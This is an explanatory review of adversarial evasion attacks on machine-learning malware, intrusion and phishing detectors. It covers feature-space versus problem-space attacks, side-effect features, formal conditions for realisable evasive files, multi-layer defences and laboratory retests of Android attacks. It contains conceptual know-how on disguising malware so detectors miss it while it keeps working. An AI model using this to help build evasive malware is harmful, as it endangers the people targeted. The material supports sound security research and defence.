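# End-to-end adversarial attacks in cyber security: from a working malicious input to the deployed system

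## What an end-to-end attack has to achieve

An adversarial attack in cyber security is an attempt to alter a malicious input so that a machine-learning model classifies it as harmless. The input may be a program, a document, a stream of network traffic or a phishing page (a web page that imitates a real one to collect passwords). Security companies adopted these models because the older method, matching files against hand-written signatures of known malware, fails when an attacker changes a few details or writes something new. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first demonstrated attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute deceptive inputs, and NIST counts more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

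Much of that work ends once the model produces the wrong output. For an attacker with a real target, this is an early step, because the altered file still has to run, evade any other monitoring, and do its damage on the target's computer.

### From a file to a verdict

A detector is a model or program that labels an input as malicious or benign. Many learned detectors first reduce the input to a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and classify that list rather than the input itself.

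*Delphi Scanner* (Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues, 2026) describes a small malware detector for Windows programs. A Windows program carries a table of the operating-system functions it uses, such as CreateFileW, which creates or opens a file. The scanner converts each function name in this table to its number in a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 names, then cuts or pads the list to 512 entries. A neural network turns the 512 numbers into a score that estimates the probability that the program is malware. If the score reaches the threshold, 0.5 by default, the scanner labels the program "malware", and otherwise "benign".

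Other detectors measure far more. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 3.2 million files and a feature format that turns each file into 2,568 numbers. These numbers record the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look (the entropy), which of 76 telltale text patterns appear, what the file headers contain, details of any code-signing certificates (such as how many there are and whether the certificate is self-signed), and which of dozens of errors a standard parser reports.

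Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold, and a lower threshold causes more false alarms. Joyce and colleagues trained a standard model on their data and found that it caught 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it also flagged 1% of benign files. That rate is unusable for a large mail service. Google says Gmail's malware scanner processes more than 300 billion attachments a week. If nearly all of them are harmless, a 1% rate would produce about three billion false alarms a week. Many uses need a rate below 0.1%, and reaching it requires a higher threshold, which lets more malware through. So a claim that an attack "evaded the detector" means little without the threshold, because a file that scores 0.6 goes undetected at a threshold of 0.7 but is flagged at 0.5.

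Network traffic and web pages go through the same chain. For traffic, the unit is usually a flow, the packets that two machines exchange in one connection. Typical features are the number of packets, their sizes, the duration of the flow and the time between packets. For a web page, the features may come from its address, source code or appearance, or from the server that hosts it.

The file features above are all static because the detector computes them without running the file. Dynamic features come from running the file in isolation and recording what it does. Static analysis is fast and safe, but it reveals little about a packed file, which keeps its real content compressed or encrypted until it runs. Dynamic analysis can record what that content does once it runs, but it takes longer and can miss malware that checks for a test environment and stays inactive there.

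### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model mislabels it. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, write the search for one as a minimisation problem:

find the smallest r such that f(x + r) ≠ f(x), with x + r ∈ D.

Here x is the original input, f the detector, r the change and D the set of admissible inputs. When the input is a program or a network packet, most of the difficulty is in finding a change that keeps it in D. D hardly restricts changes to an image, since any grid of valid pixel colours is a picture.

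An attacker who can see inside the model can do much of the search with calculus. The fast gradient sign method (Goodfellow et al., 2015) calculates whether raising or lowering each input number would increase the model's error, then moves every number by the same small amount ε in that direction. The change to the input x is r = ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss(x, y)), where y is the correct label.

A *feature-space attack* changes only the feature vector, the numbers that a detector computes from a file and judges. It produces a vector that scores as benign, but not a file. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that the computation from file to features generally has no inverse, so an attacker who knows which numbers would pass still has no simple way to build malware that has them. In a *problem-space attack*, the attacker changes the real file, packet or page, and the detector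 computes features from the changed version. *PhishLang* (2024) makes the same distinction for phishing pages and describes recent work as moving towards changes in the page itself. An altered object is a *realisable input* if it can exist, is valid in its format and still does what the attacker needs.

Researchers can make feature-space attacks more realistic by limiting which features change and keeping their values consistent. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of intrusion detectors, the simulated attacker may change 42 features over which a sender has some control, such as the size and timing of outgoing packets, but may not alter the server's replies. After every change, the procedure rounds whole-number features and puts each minimum, mean and maximum back in order. These corrections remove obviously impossible values, but they don't guarantee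 that any real sequence of packets would produce the corrected numbers.

### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients directly. NIST treats this as a worst case, useful mainly for testing defences. A *black-box* attacker can only submit inputs, called *queries*, and see the outputs. Some systems return a score, which lets the attacker estimate the gradient by trying neighbouring inputs. The search is slower when a system returns only the label. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Even that may be too many against a security service, because cloud services can charge for each query and, as Rosenberg and colleagues warn, a burst of queries from one computer can arouse suspicion.

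A *transfer attack* avoids most of this exposure. The attacker trains a substitute model, prepares the adversarial example on it with white-box access, and then uses the example against the real target. This often works because different models tend to make some of the same mistakes. An image altered to make one model output a particular wrong label rarely makes another model output that same label. This problem doesn't arise with a two-label detector, because there is only one wrong label for a malicious file.

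Sources use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box differently. NIST classes an attacker who sees the model's scores as black-box, while the 2021 survey by Rosenberg and colleagues calls the same attacker grey-box. *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues, 2020) uses the phrase "white-box knowledge" of the score. Anyone comparing studies should therefore check what information the attacker received. Below, black-box includes attackers who see scores.

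### Why methods from image research do not carry over

Most of these techniques come from image recognition, where an altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. The 2021 survey by Rosenberg and colleagues gives several reasons why security is harder, starting with the need to preserve function. Replacing a program's call to WriteFile with one to ReadFile changes what the program does, and changing an arbitrary byte of its code may make it crash. Network packets are just as easy to break. A program can also run different code depending on what is on the machine, so an altered program that works in one test may fail on another computer.

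Many security features are also discrete, so a "small" change has no clear meaning. A pixel can be darkened gradually, but there is no slightly different version of a call to WriteFile. ReadFile also operates on files but reads instead of writing, while RegSetValueEx writes to the Windows registry instead of a file. Neither is obviously the smaller change from WriteFile, and an attacker can't apply a gradient step that moves 3% of the way towards one of them because no call exists in between.

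Programs also vary in length, from kilobytes to gigabytes, whereas image classifiers resize every picture to a fixed grid. If a detector reads only the beginning of a 100 MB file, it misses malicious code near the end. *Malformer* (2026) describes a later model that reads sequences of more than 100 million steps without cutting them, so it also reads the code near the end of such a file.

Detectors also mix several types of feature, some harder to change than others. Appending text to the end of a Windows program is easy, but Rosenberg and colleagues had to build a framework to add function calls without breaking the program. Changing one feature can also change others. Rosenberg and colleagues noted in their 2020 paper that added text also alters the file's entropy, which a detector may take into account. Features that change in this way because the object must stay valid are called *side-effect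 features*. In network traffic, time, bytes and packet counts depend on one another, according to *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), so changing one can disturb the rest or set off another alarm. According to the 2021 survey, there is no numerical measure of how difficult each feature is to change, and researchers rely on expert opinion.

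In one respect, however, the malware author has more freedom than the image attacker. An altered picture must still look right to a person, but nobody looks at a program's bytes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sample with 1,000 changed bytes is as valid as one with ten, provided it remains malicious. *PLAA* (2026) argues similarly that obeying the protocol matters more for traffic than resembling the original. The "smallest r" in the formula therefore poorly describes what a security attacker wants, and a guarantee of safety against only small changes is of little use to a defender.

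### The four stages

An attack on a whole system has to succeed at each of these:

1. **Evasion.** The model misjudges the altered input.
2. **Function.** The input still works: it is valid in its format and does what the attacker built it to do.
3. **Passage.** It gets past the other layers, such as signature scans, behaviour monitoring and human analysts.
4. **Effect.** It reaches the target environment and works there.

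In a hypothetical case, an attacker wants to get a PDF invoice to a clerk in a company's accounts department. The invoice installs a password-stealing program when opened in an outdated PDF reader. The company's mail gateway runs a static model with a threshold of 0.8, and the invoice scores 0.97.

The attacker alters the file and the score drops to 0.35. This is evasion, and many experiments would count it as a success. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of originally detected inputs that the detector labels benign after they are altered.

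But the alteration may have damaged the document. If the invoice no longer opens, or opens without installing anything, the attacker has produced a harmless file and the model's "benign" label is arguably correct. The *functional rate* is the share of altered inputs that keep their original behaviour under a stated test. Checking that a file opens without an error is a much weaker test than observing it steal a password.

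Even if the invoice still works, the gateway also compares it with known signatures and may open it in a sandbox. This is an isolated environment in which the service executes an attachment and analyses its side effects on the operating system, according to Google's *Increase email security with the security sandbox for Gmail beta* (2019). The attacker's edits lowered a static score but did not change the behaviour, so the sandbox can observe the same installation as before. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), which reports an attack on static detectors, lists as a limitation that dynamic monitoring may still catch the samples. A person may also review the message. Gmail, for example, lets a company divert suspicious messages to a quarantine, where an administrator reviews them before delivery, according to Google's *Advanced phishing and malware protection*.

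The layers that check the invoice depend on settings the attacker cannot see. According to Google's *Gmail Security Sandbox overview*, the sandbox is off by default, and administrators can switch it on for a single department. If the invented company switched it on only for accounts, the invoice could fail there but succeed in the warehouse. A file that evades detection at first may also be caught later. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning site VirusTotal initially detected. When the products scanned the files again at least 30 days later, enough of them flagged each file for the researchers to label it malicious.

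After the invoice arrives, the clerk still has to open it in the outdated reader, on a machine where the hidden program can run and send the passwords out. If the company updated its reader last week, the attack fails even though the invoice evaded every detector.

Losses at each stage compound. Suppose 90 of 100 altered invoices evade the model, 80% of those still work, half of the working ones pass the other layers, and half of those take effect. An attack with a 90% success rate against the model then takes effect only 18 times in 100. Real studies seldom allow even this calculation, because the rates have to come from the same samples. An edit drastic enough to fool the model may also break the file, so multiplying an evasion rate from one paper by a functional rate from another can give a meaningless number. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*,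 Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) identify the habit of studying models in isolation as a gap between research and practice, where models form part of larger pipelines.

### Three meanings of "end-to-end"

The literature uses "end-to-end attack" in different senses. In the 2021 survey by Rosenberg and colleagues, an end-to-end attack produces a functional sample, such as a program that runs or a phishing address that works, rather than an altered feature vector. The 2020 paper likewise equates end-to-end adversarial examples with "runnable malware". This definition covers evasion and function. The survey also calls any such attack a concrete real-life attack, which goes too far, because a runnable file does no harm if the next layer of defence stops it.

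Nasr and colleagues use "end-to-end attack" to mean one that gets through a live service. Their example is an altered malicious PDF that they sent through Gmail to a second account of their own.

Machine-learning engineers use "end-to-end" in an unrelated sense, for a model that learns directly from raw data without hand-made features. Brahimi and colleagues apply the term in this sense to malware detectors that read a program's bytes. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces that line of work from convolutional networks to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. An "end-to-end malware model" is therefore a kind of target, and an attack on one is not necessarily end-to-end.

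From here on, "end-to-end attack" means an attack tested through all four stages: evasion, function, passage and effect. A "problem-space attack" is one that stops at a working file, and a "raw-byte model" is a detector that learns from bytes.

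## What formal analysis shows about realisable inputs

A mathematical description of the first two stages, evasion and function, answers some questions that experiments cannot. It gives conditions under which a working evasive file exists and explains why a feature vector that fools the model may not correspond to any file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) developed this description, and later studies of malware and network traffic still use its terms.

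### From features back to files

Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects, such as programs or PDFs, the problem space Z, and the set of feature vectors the feature space X. The *feature mapping* φ turns an object z into its vector x:

φ(z) = x.

In the small Windows scanner described earlier, φ is the step that turns a program's table of function names into 512 numbers. The detector then computes how well x fits each label. With only two labels, the attacker cares about the difference:

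f(x) = (fit to "malicious") − (fit to "benign").

The detector labels the object benign if f(x) is below zero. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises f(x + δ) under a set of rules, Ω. For example, Ω might let the attacker add features but not remove them. Because the attacker wants the lowest score, the size of the change matters only if Ω limits it. The formula in the previous section instead gives the smallest change that alters the verdict.

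An attacker who finds a good δ must still build a file whose vector is x + δ. This is the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. Often φ has no inverse, for two reasons. First, many files can share one vector, but this hardly matters to an attacker, who can use any of them that works. Second, some vectors correspond to no file. For example, a vector can record a file size of 10 kilobytes and 20 kilobytes of text, but no such file can exist. *Tarallo* (2025), which studies attacks on detectors that read a program's sequence of operating-system calls, starts from the same difficulty.

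An attacker can sometimes manage without an inverse. In an image classifier, the features change smoothly as the pixels change, so φ is differentiable and the attacker can use its gradient to find which pixels to alter. Software rarely allows this. Drebin, an Android malware detector that many of these studies attack, records only whether each permission, function call or web address is present in an app, as a 1 or a 0, so there is no gradient to trace back to the code. Pierazzi and colleagues count even MalConv, a raw-byte model, among the detectors whose mapping has neither an inverse nor a derivative. Against such a detector, the attacker has to try real edits and observe their effects.

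### What counts as a valid edit

A transformation T turns an object z into another object, T(z), and an attack usually applies several transformations in a row. Pierazzi and colleagues require the result to satisfy four constraints, which they together call Γ.

*Available transformations* are the edits the attacker can make automatically. An attacker without a program's source code may be able to add code but not safely remove any.

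*Preserved semantics* means that the altered object still does what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so the definition relies on a list of tests. The original z and the altered T(z) are equivalent if every test gives the same result for both. If the only test is whether an app installs, an altered app that installs and then crashes counts as equivalent to the original.

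*Plausibility* means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This is hard to check automatically, and some researchers have asked programmers to judge whether altered source code looked handwritten.

*Robustness to preprocessing* means that routine clean-up leaves the altered object, T(z), unchanged. If A is a clean-up operation, such as removing code that can never run, then A(T(z)) must equal T(z). Taken literally, this is stricter than an attacker needs, because a file that loses a few bytes in cleaning but still evades the detector would break the rule. The extended journal version, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), replaces this requirement with "absent artifacts", meaning that the edits leave no telltale traces.

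These requirements can conflict. Pierazzi and colleagues built an Android attack that copies code from harmless apps into malicious ones. To preserve the malicious behaviour, they placed the copied code behind a condition that is never true, so it never runs. Clean-up tools search for code that never runs, so the researchers also had to make the condition hard for static analysis to resolve. A later retest still found altered apps that no longer behaved as before.

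Γ determines Ω, because the possible edits to a file determine the possible changes to its vector. Γ is usually stricter than Ω. For example, Γ can include a rule that the altered program should be about as large as a normal one, but Ω cannot express that rule if the detector doesn't measure size.

### Side-effect features

To add one function call to a program, the attacker may also have to supply valid arguments and import the library that contains the function. Each of these additions can change further features. Pierazzi and colleagues write the side effects as a vector η, so that the real file has the features

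φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η,

where δ* is the change that the feature-space attack recommended. The attacker's full problem is then:

choose available transformations T to minimise f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ* + η), subject to T(z) ⊨ Γ.

Some attackers search by making random edits and keeping the useful ones. Others use the gradient as a rough guide to which real edit to try next. With either method, η can raise or lower the score, because the edits that keep a program valid are unrelated to the gradient.

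A three-feature detector for Android apps, adapted from an example by Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, shows how much this can matter. Let its score be

−0.5·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 1·x₃ − 0.7,

and let it label an app malicious if the score is above 0. The attacker's app has feature 2 only.

| Change | Features | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | malicious |
| Delete feature 2 on paper | (0, 0, 0) | −0.7 | benign |
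| Delete feature 2 in the real app | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | malicious |
| Add feature 1 in the real app | (1, 1, 0) | −0.2 | benign |

In feature space, deleting feature 2 is the better of the two single changes. But in the real app, the edit that hides feature 2 also introduces feature 3, which has the same weight, so the attacker gains nothing. The intended change is δ* = (0, −1, 0) and the side effect is η = (0, 0, 1). Adding feature 1 has no side effects, and it works.

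The same edit can have different side effects in different apps. If another app already has features 2 and 3, its score is 1.3. Hiding feature 2 cannot introduce feature 3 a second time, so η is zero and the score drops by the full 1.0, to 0.3. An attacker who measured the edit on the first app would wrongly conclude that it is useless.

Side effects also explain why an attacker might aim well below the threshold. The successful edit in the table leaves a margin of 0.2, so one unexpected feature with a weight of 0.3 would cause the app to be classified as malicious again. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that if the feature-space attack has found the lowest possible score under Ω, the real file's score can at best equal it. If the attack stops just past the threshold, side effects may lower or raise the score.

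### When a working attack exists

Pierazzi and colleagues prove a necessary condition and a sufficient one. The necessary condition is that a feature-space attack exists:

if some T has T(z) ⊨ Γ and f(φ(T(z))) < 0, then some δ ⊨ Ω has f(x + δ) < 0.

When a real edited file evades the detector, the difference between its vector and the original, δ = φ(T(z)) − x, includes every side effect of the edit. Ω must permit δ because a valid edit produced it, and adding δ to x gives the same benign score as the edited file. Every successful attack on a file therefore gives a successful attack on the vector. In the example, the real edit that adds feature 1 corresponds to δ = (1, 0, 0), which also evades the detector when added to the original vector.

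If no permitted change to the vector evades the detector, no working file will, so a defender can establish this without building any files. But this holds only if Ω permits every change that a real edit can produce, and researchers often choose a tighter Ω for convenience. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack for allowing at most 20 changed features, because copying in a piece of code can add many features at once. They tested their own attack on Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attack did have to change more features, but it still evaded the detector with every app that the copying tool managed to process, so counting changed features had overstated the strength of the defence.

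So the direction of the error depends on Ω. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a study of attacks on intrusion detectors for industrial networks, says the formalism explains why feature-space success rates systematically overestimate realisable ones. That follows if Ω is wide enough and the search finds the best δ. If Ω is too tight, a feature-space test can miss attacks that work on real files.

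The sufficient condition adds a second requirement to the existence of a feature-space attack. For every permitted change to the vector, there must be a valid edit that produces exactly that change:

for every δ ⊨ Ω, some T has T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

The attacker can then produce a file that realises the successful δ* without side effects, and the detector gives that file the same benign score. The proof constructs the file one feature at a time. If the attacker has, for each feature, an edit that changes it by any amount without changing the others, applying those edits in turn produces δ*. Image attacks come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately.

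An attack exists if some edit produces δ*, but Pierazzi and colleagues require edits for every δ because an attacker may not know which edit produces δ*, but can build that edit from edits that each change one feature. They add that an attacker who can freely change only some features can limit the search to those.

Most malware meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. In the three-feature example, the sufficient condition fails because no edit removes feature 2 by itself, yet the attacker succeeds by adding feature 1. Now suppose the attacker cannot add feature 1. The necessary condition still holds, since deleting feature 2 would work in feature space, but the only edit the attacker can actually make leaves the score at 0.3, so no attack exists. The theorems don't determine whether an attack exists in such cases, so someone has to try the edits.

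### Can an attacker predict the side effects?

Pierazzi and colleagues hold that where φ is neither invertible nor differentiable, as in software, it is generally infeasible or impossible to compute the exact impact of side effects in advance. Their reason is that nobody can write Γ as a formula. An attacker cannot differentiate a program's behaviour under a list of tests or its plausibility to an analyst.

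Scano and colleagues disagree, at least about Drebin. They record the effects of every available edit in an *encoding matrix* E, with one row per feature and one column per edit. An entry is +1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it hides it and 0 if it does neither. If t is a list of ones and zeros that marks the chosen edits, the new feature vector is

x′ = x + Π(Et),

where Π corrects impossible values. For instance, two edits that both add the same feature would otherwise give it the value 2.

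For the three-feature detector, the edit that adds feature 1 has the column (1, 0, 0), and the edit that hides feature 2 has the column (0, −1, 1). Multiplying the detector's weights by these columns gives the net effect of each edit on the score, −0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. The attacker therefore knows before changing the app that only the first edit helps. For a linear detector like Drebin, the attacker picks the edits that lower the score most. For a non-linear one, the attacker applies a few edits, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

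Drebin suits this method unusually well because its features are largely names and addresses that appear in the app, so Scano and colleagues could fill in the matrix by matching text. A fixed matrix would not work for the 2,568-number Windows format described earlier, because the effect of appended bytes on a file's entropy depends on the bytes already in it. Scano and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reliable estimate of E. When they could only approximate it and unexpected side effects appeared, they applied one edit at a time and dropped those that didn't help.

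The two groups' positions are closer than they seem. Pierazzi and colleagues estimated the side effects of their own attack by inserting each piece of harmless code into a nearly empty app and recording which features appeared. Scano and colleagues repaired a fault in that attack, reran it on 100 apps per detector, and compared the estimates with the finished apps. Against Drebin, the estimate was 5.0 changed features on average, but the actual figure was 20.7. Against Sec-SVM, the figures were 13.3 and 26.6. The features missing from the estimates came from extra code that the copying tool imported to make the inserted pieces fit, and Scano and colleagues agree that an attacker cannot feasibly estimate these in advance. Their own attack avoids the problem by making much smaller edits. It changed 1.0 feature on average against Drebin and 6.2 against Sec-SVM, as few as an attack on the vectors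 alone.

That evidence supports the original warning for large transplants of code but contradicts it for small edits to a detector with simple features. Two of the original authors, Pierazzi and Cavallaro, have since relied on prediction in *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026). *REPLICANT* trains a program to choose which pieces of harmless code to add to Android malware. It treats each piece's effect on the features as "known in advance", so the search can run on vectors. For Drebin, the team had 3,143 pieces with precomputed effects. How far the results carry over to finished apps depends on whether those effects include everything the copying tool imports.

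### Rules for tables of features

Many network detectors receive a table with one row per flow and one column per feature. Researchers who attack them often define rules for a valid row instead of building packets. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) write the rules for a row x as g(x) ≤ b, where each line of g is a calculation on the features and b holds the limits. A rule could require, for example, that the smallest packet in a flow be no larger than the average packet. Their attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the label while x + δ satisfies every rule, and they count a success only if both conditions hold.

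Counting this way makes a large difference. On an intrusion-detection dataset, a standard gradient attack that ignored the rules succeeded on 2.2% of rows, and the new method on 83.8%. An earlier genetic search that also respected the rules reached 63.4%, and matched the new method when Nishad and colleagues gave both more computation. The gradient attack may still have fooled the model often, but with rows that broke a rule and so didn't count.

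A success in such a study is not necessarily an evasion either. Nishad and colleagues also looked for a single change that would work on many rows at once, starting from normal traffic. A success there meant that the detector raised a false alarm, not that it missed an intrusion.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that certain flow features are exact functions of others, so changing one alone gives a record that no real flow could produce. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) builds such mathematical dependencies into a single change meant to work on many flows. Column types matter too. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack designed for images gave the connection-state column a very different mix of values from the original traffic. A constrained version followed the table's logic and took little extra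 time.

When nobody has written the rules down, researchers can infer them from data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes CaFA, an attack that finds combinations of values that never occur together, alters a row, and uses a logic solver to check the result. If the row breaks a rule, the solver lets some features change and searches for values that satisfy the rules. Nishad and colleagues instead look for a weighted sum of features that stays near zero in normal data, and require altered rows to keep it below the normal average plus one standard deviation. Learned rules like this can reject genuine rows and accept impossible ones. If the sums followed a bell curve, about one genuine normal row in six would break this rule.

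All these rules belong to Ω, and an attacker who has a legal row must still generate packets that produce it. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri and colleagues (2026) altered flow features without enforcing any protocol rules. They treat the resulting errors as a weakness of the model and do not claim that an attacker could send such traffic.

### More than one detector

The formalism describes one detector that judges one object. A product with several layers may compute different features in each layer, so an attacker needs a single edit that satisfies them all:

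f₁(φ₁(T(z))) < 0, f₂(φ₂(T(z))) < 0, and so on.

An edit that helps an attacker evade one layer can make another layer more likely to detect the attack. Suppose a second detector also examines the three-feature app, using the score 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ − 0.6. It gives the original app −0.1 and lets it through. Once the attacker adds feature 1 to fool the first detector, the second gives the app 0.4 and flags it. Plausibility and robustness to preprocessing cover human inspection and clean-up tools, but only as conditions that the attacker is assumed to know and check beforehand.

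The formalism also places no penalty on queries, but McFadden and colleagues add one. Their program loses one point for each edit and one for each submission that the detector catches, and gains a large reward for evading it. With at most 20 queries per app, it evaded the target for 78.8% of apps on average, across many pairings of a substitute model with a target. A control version that chose its edits and when to submit at random had a success rate of 59.4%. Most of the success therefore came from having a good stock of edits, which the formalism calls the available transformations, and a smaller part from choosing well among them. One point per detection is a mild penalty, though, because a security company that catches a sample can block the sender or add a signature for the file, which also hinders later attempts.

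The equations also do not model delivery. The attacker chooses where to run the tests for preserved semantics, and the victim's computer may have different software, so an input that passes the tests may not work there.

### From one attempt to many

Probabilities offer a simple way to add the missing stages. Write E for evasion, F for function, L for passage through the other layers and W for working in the target environment. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

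P(E) × P(F | E) × P(L | E, F) × P(W | E, F, L),

where the bar means "given". With the invented values 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, the result is 0.189, or about 0.19.

Papers seldom report rates in this conditional form. For AdvDroidZero, an earlier Android attack, Scano and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 84% against Drebin after 40 queries. In a separate check of a sample of the attack's altered apps, 56% kept their behaviour. They multiply the two kinds of rate to estimate that 48% of apps both evade and work. This estimate is right if evasive apps work as often as the sampled ones. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 40%, if no app fails both tests, to 56%, if every working app also evades.

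An attacker who fails can try again. If ten attempts were independent and each had a chance of 0.189, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.189)¹⁰ ≈ 0.88.

This would make a weak attack look almost certain to succeed. But attempts against the same target share many of the same obstacles. Suppose the 0.7 means that 70% of targets run the vulnerable software, and that a target doesn't change between attempts. Against a vulnerable target, each attempt then succeeds with a chance of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, and ten attempts succeed at least once with a chance of about 0.96. Against the other 30% of targets, every attempt fails. Overall the chance is 0.7 × 0.96, or about 0.67. The more the attempts have in common, the less repetition helps:

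| What stays the same across all ten attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| Whether the target runs the vulnerable software | 0.67 |
| That, and whether the other layers block this kind of file | 0.35 |
| Everything | 0.19 |

In every row, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.189, and ten attempts average about 1.9 successes. The average stays the same because, in the lower rows, attempts succeed repeatedly against a few targets and never against the rest. Dependence between attempts therefore matters much more to an attacker targeting one particular company than to one who sends a file to thousands of strangers and counts the total successes.

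Defenders can also react to failed attempts. If each failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be only about 0.33. Attackers learn from failures too, which raises their chance of success. Which effect is larger depends on how much the target reveals and how quickly its owners respond.

Even in a laboratory where no defender responds, extra attempts succeed less often than they would if attempts were independent. Scano and colleagues report that AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin with 65 of 100 apps within ten queries. If each further batch of ten queries had the same chance of success with every remaining app, about 98 would have evaded Drebin after 40 queries. Only 84 did, and the last 20 queries added just four of those, because some apps were harder to disguise than others.

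## Laboratory tests of whether altered malware still works

An attack success rate is based on a model's verdicts, so researchers need a separate test to find out whether the altered programs still steal data or send text messages. They disagree about what that test should be. Some check that the file has a valid format, some start the program and see whether it crashes, and a few compare what the program does before and after the edit. The result can depend on which test they use. In one experiment by Scano and colleagues, all 100 altered apps installed normally, but none of the 50 that the researchers then tried to run got past start-up.

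### From a valid file to the same behaviour

The weakest evidence is a format check, which never starts the program. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tests a defence for Windows detectors against attacks that supposedly keep malware working. It reports that 92.4% of the altered files passed checks on their structure, sections, table of imported functions and entropy. A file can pass all four checks and still crash immediately, and entropy has little to do with whether a program runs. The paper also appears to apply the 92.4% twice by mistake. It multiplies the 29.3% evasion rate by 92.4% to get about 27%, which it reports as the share with preserved function, then seems to multiply by 92.4% again to get an overall success rate of 24.9%.

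Android researchers have a longer ladder of tests. An Android app is a compressed archive that contains compiled code, resources such as images, and a manifest, which declares the app's components and permissions. To alter an app, an attacker unpacks the archive, edits it, rebuilds it and signs it again. Each further test requires more of the result:

| Test | What the researcher observes | What can still be wrong |
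|---|---|---|
| Build | The tools produce a signed app | The phone may reject it |
| Install | The phone accepts the app | Android checks much of the code only when the app loads it |
| Launch | The app opens without crashing | Malicious code in the background may never have started |
| Log | The system log shows no fatal error | The app may skip a malicious step without an error |
| Trace | The app calls the same system functions as the original | The calls may have different contents or no effect |

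Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier Android attacks. Two of the evaluations checked only that the altered apps could be built. Most of the others also installed or launched some apps, often by hand and on only a few samples. None compared execution traces, and none of the ten teams published the code for its functionality test.

For their own test, Scano and colleagues ran the original app and the altered one on a physical phone for four minutes per pair. One tool opened each app and worked through its buttons and menus in a fixed order, so that both versions received similar input. Another recorded calls to system functions that matter for security, such as those for storage, networking and communication between apps. An altered app passed if the log showed no fatal error, the attack's camouflage code never ran, and its trace included every monitored function that the original had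 called.

### How a trace comparison goes wrong

A broken app can pass this test, because the published rule compares only which functions appear in the two traces, not their order or arguments. For example, DroidBreaker, the team's own attack, can encrypt the web addresses in an app to hide them from the detector. If the decryption failed, the app might call the same network function as before but try to contact a server that doesn't exist, and the traces would still match.

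Some of the original apps may also do nothing when run. Malware often waits for instructions from a remote server, and many of the apps in this experiment date from 2018, so some of those servers are probably offline. If the original makes no monitored calls during its four-minute run, any altered version that doesn't crash will pass, because there are no calls to check for.

The same happens with malware that detects a test environment and stays inactive, because the researcher sees neither version do anything and records a match. Scano and colleagues used a physical phone partly because many malicious apps detect emulators, the programs that imitate a phone on a computer. But recording the calls required a phone with its built-in restrictions removed, and malware can check for that too. They reply that a tester can get round such checks. A four-minute run also reveals little about an app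 that waits an hour before it steals anything. And because a program can behave differently on another machine, a single run checks only part of its behaviour.

Random variation causes the opposite error, in which a working app fails the test. *Tarallo* lists several reasons why two runs of the same malware differ. The machine may have less free memory or a different network connection, the operating system may schedule parallel tasks in another order, and some malware makes random choices to frustrate analysts. If the original happens to call a function in its only recorded run and the altered version doesn't, the comparison counts the altered version as broken.

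A researcher can measure this error by running the unaltered original twice and applying the same rule to the two traces. If 10% of originals fail this comparison with themselves, a functional rate of 90% is what we would expect if the alterations broke nothing. Scano and colleagues report no such control.

### Four Android attacks, retested

The retest covered DroidBreaker and three older attacks: the code-copying attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, ADE (2020) and AdvDroidZero (2023). ADE adds content and renames or hides parts of the original app. AdvDroidZero copies whole components from harmless apps, guided only by the detector's output. Scano and colleagues ran the build and installation tests on up to 100 altered apps per attack and the more demanding log and trace tests on a random 50.

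| Attack | Built and installed | No fatal error in the log | Kept its trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi, original code | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi, one fix | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi, two fixes | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE, apps released by its authors | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
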